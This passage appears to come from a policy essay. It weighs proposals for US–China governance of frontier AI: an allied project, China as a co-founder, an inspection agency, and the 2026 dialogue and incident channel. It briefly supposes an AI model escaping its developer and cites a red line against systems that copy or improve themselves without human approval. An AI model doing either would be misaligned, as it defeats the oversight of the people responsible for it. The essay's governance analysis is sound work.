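An allied project would also need to make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments. MacAskill expects democracies to be more willing to compromise, trade and reflect on moral questions. He adds that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than any one of its members, because most democratic leaders do not want to be dictators, even if a few do.

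In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge makes a related case for an allied partnership, which he thinks would be safer, more peaceful and less adversarial than a project run by one state or by big technology companies. He expected a leading training run in 2030 to need tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts, at a cumulative cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies and states could afford. The partnership would begin with a pilot, grow gradually and absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come in the fifth and last phase.

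Belfield's order, with allies first and China later, is easy to defend on practical grounds. The United States already shares secrets with its allies, and together they could offer China more than they could separately. But by the time China came to negotiate, the allies would have combined their chips and researchers, and China would have few ways to change the terms.

### What an excluded rival might do

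MacAskill knows that a rival could spoil his plan, so he wants outsiders to benefit enough that they have no reason to steal weights, race or engage in brinkmanship. The benefits for China look much too small. As a non-member in good standing, it would receive about 0.9% of the equity, which by the calculation above is enough only if China thinks its chance of winning the race is no more than about 1%.

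This comparison somewhat understates what the plan offers China, which would also get the other benefits of good standing, including the promise to respect its sovereignty. If China expected to lose the race badly, that promise could be worth more than all the money, but it is also the benefit China could least enforce after losing.

The project might speed up the race. MacAskill wants very large training runs so that the founders can pause later, but Chinese analysts would see the runs years before they saw any pause. According to Asia Times, the consensus in China is that more American curbs would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. A ban on supplying chips to countries not in good standing would be much harsher than today's curbs.

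Supporters of an allied project can fairly reply that China is already racing. If China would race just as hard against American companies acting alone, excluding it from a coalition does not intensify the race, and the coalition at least restrains the United States. This argument is strongest if the lead is long and the project actually uses it to pause. A four-month pause would use up more than half of a lead of about seven months.

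### China as a founder

Making China a founder deals with the rival's condition directly. If China received every model, it would have much less reason to steal one, and if it hosted half of the machines, it would have less reason to bomb the rest. China would also help write the rules. The Soviet Union took part in negotiating the Inmarsat treaty and joined, whereas Intelsat's founders in 1964 offered it terms they had already settled.

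The leading state's condition is then the obstacle. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports Bessent's warning in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. A government that thinks this way will see sharing any model as a step towards losing the race.

Some objections would remain even with a willing president. As an equal partner, China would have a say over the values built into the model and could use it to watch and censor its own citizens. It would probably do this with Chinese models anyway, so the added harm depends on how much better the joint model is. The two countries would deadlock more often than allies would. Japan, India and Taiwan would fear that the two powers were dividing the world between them, and might start their own programmes.

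The founders of an allied project could write China's terms of entry into the first treaty. China might get a reserved share of the votes, machines on Chinese soil and a copy of each model in return for closing its programme outside the project by a fixed date. Washington would give up little on the day it signed. China could see the offer before the allies had pulled far ahead, and would have a reason to hold off on sabotage in the meantime. But the founders could amend the terms before China joined, unless the treaty required China's consent to any change from the first day.

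### An inspection agency instead

Some critics think a joint laboratory would distract from more useful work. They argue that the world lacks enforcement and political will rather than research, so governments should first agree on red lines (things no AI developer may do) and then create a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check compliance. Founding such an agency would also be far easier than merging companies whose chief executives compete fiercely.

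Belfield's paper proposes both an inspection agency and an allied project, so the two could coexist. His International AI Agency would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. It would start by testing frontier models, then set standards, monitor compliance and finally pilot data centre inspections. States without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this restriction could work because many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has six to 59 manufacturers.

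The chip incentive is least likely to sway China, the state that matters most. According to AsiaOne, Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the best chip China can buy under licence, and Bessent said China had ordered few of them while it built its own. Better chips might still tempt Beijing, but Washington would have to reverse its present policy to offer them.

Inspection requires less trust than a joint laboratory in one important respect, because there is no common model for a host to seize and each state keeps its own laboratories if the agreement collapses. The two governments also do not have to agree on each side's share. If inspections cut the loss caused by racing from 10% to 7%, the leading state's expected value rises from 72 to 74.4 and the rival's from 18 to 18.6. Both gain, though the leading state would refuse if the rules lowered its chance of winning from 80% to below about 77%. A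 rule that slowed only the largest training runs might lower it that far.

The nuclear comparison, however, makes the idea look more workable than it is. The IAEA mainly inspects states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their own facilities to open. An AI agency would have to inspect the two leading powers. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. Those inspectors only had to check what left the plants, whereas AI inspectors would have to find out what chips were computing, and each side would worry that the other's inspectors were spies.

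An agency also lets the race continue, so the rival remains behind. It would protect China much better against a reckless American laboratory than against a careful one that won the race.

### What the two governments have agreed

So far Washington and Beijing have agreed to much less than an agency or a laboratory. After their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries decided to open an official dialogue on AI. According to a White House fact sheet on Xi Jinping's state visit in September, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), they would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and open a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

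The fact sheet does not define an incident, so each government can presumably decide for itself what to report. A government could easily send a warning about a model that had escaped from a public company, but it might well stay silent about a secret military model, because a warning would reveal that the model existed. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also set a limit to the talks, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

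In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said the next day that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

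The Chinese account is more cautious. Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI's security risks, and for AI to stay under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua (Xiong, 2026). Xinhua reported that Trump asked for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, but did not mention joint guardrails or military decisions. The two governments may have agreed on more than Xinhua reported, or Trump may have described a general conversation as a deal.

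Neither government has given up any capability under these agreements. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including rented ones, AsiaOne reports. Bessent said competition would not affect the understanding on military use, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer because that serves its own security, whatever the other does. They would share tests for dangerous abilities, along with some safety methods. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even an adversary to use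 it.

Sheehan's plan does not depend on trust. American officials could not take a Chinese promise at face value, but in a long technical conversation they could often tell whether Chinese officials had thought seriously about a risk. He would keep chip exports out of the talks, since a government that worked on safety only to win concessions would do it badly. Leaving out exports makes the dialogue easy for Washington to accept, but it also removes what Beijing might most want in return for agreeing to more than a dialogue.

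Knowing more about a competitor carries some risk. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models an AI race in which teams can save time by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger rises when teams know one another's capabilities. That is a reason to share safety tests and incident reports before progress reports. Sheehan himself accepts that the parallel approach may not be enough.

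### Chinese views and the organisation in Shanghai

Chinese academics have written favourably about cooperation in general. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for working with the United States on AI as promising. In March 2024, Chinese computer scientists including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a statement supporting red lines, including one against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. These views fit an inspection agency better than a shared laboratory. Neither text proposes that China build a frontier model with the United States, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to such an offer.

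China's government has created its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. The agreement describes an independent intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to help make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's report does not include the voting rules, which a rival would want to read first.

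Washington has little reason to fear a seizure of model weights in Shanghai, because the organisation's announced aims do not include building models. It would more likely object that an organisation writing standards for dozens of countries could favour Chinese companies. Kratsios has already rejected what he calls "a globalist scheme of control". The agreement's promise of independence would not reassure American officials much, since staff in Shanghai would be subject to China's National Intelligence Law.

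A fairer comparison would be with a Shanghai body that built frontier AI. Suppose China offered the United States the terms in Forethought's draft, with the two countries' roles reversed. China would have 52% of the equity and half of the data centres, and its partners would hold the other founding seats. The United States could join later. Until then, it would have to stop its largest training runs in return for the right to buy access to some of the models and about 0.24% of the equity, based on its population. China and its partners would vote on whether the United States remained in good standing.

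No American president would sign that. Some of the difference is defensible, because the United States has better models and could do well without a deal, and because American courts can rule against the government in a way that Chinese courts do not. But those courts took months to decide Anthropic's case, and although a lead justifies a larger share, it doesn't make the leader's promises easier to believe. Negotiators could test each clause by asking whether their own government would accept it from a project in the other's capital.
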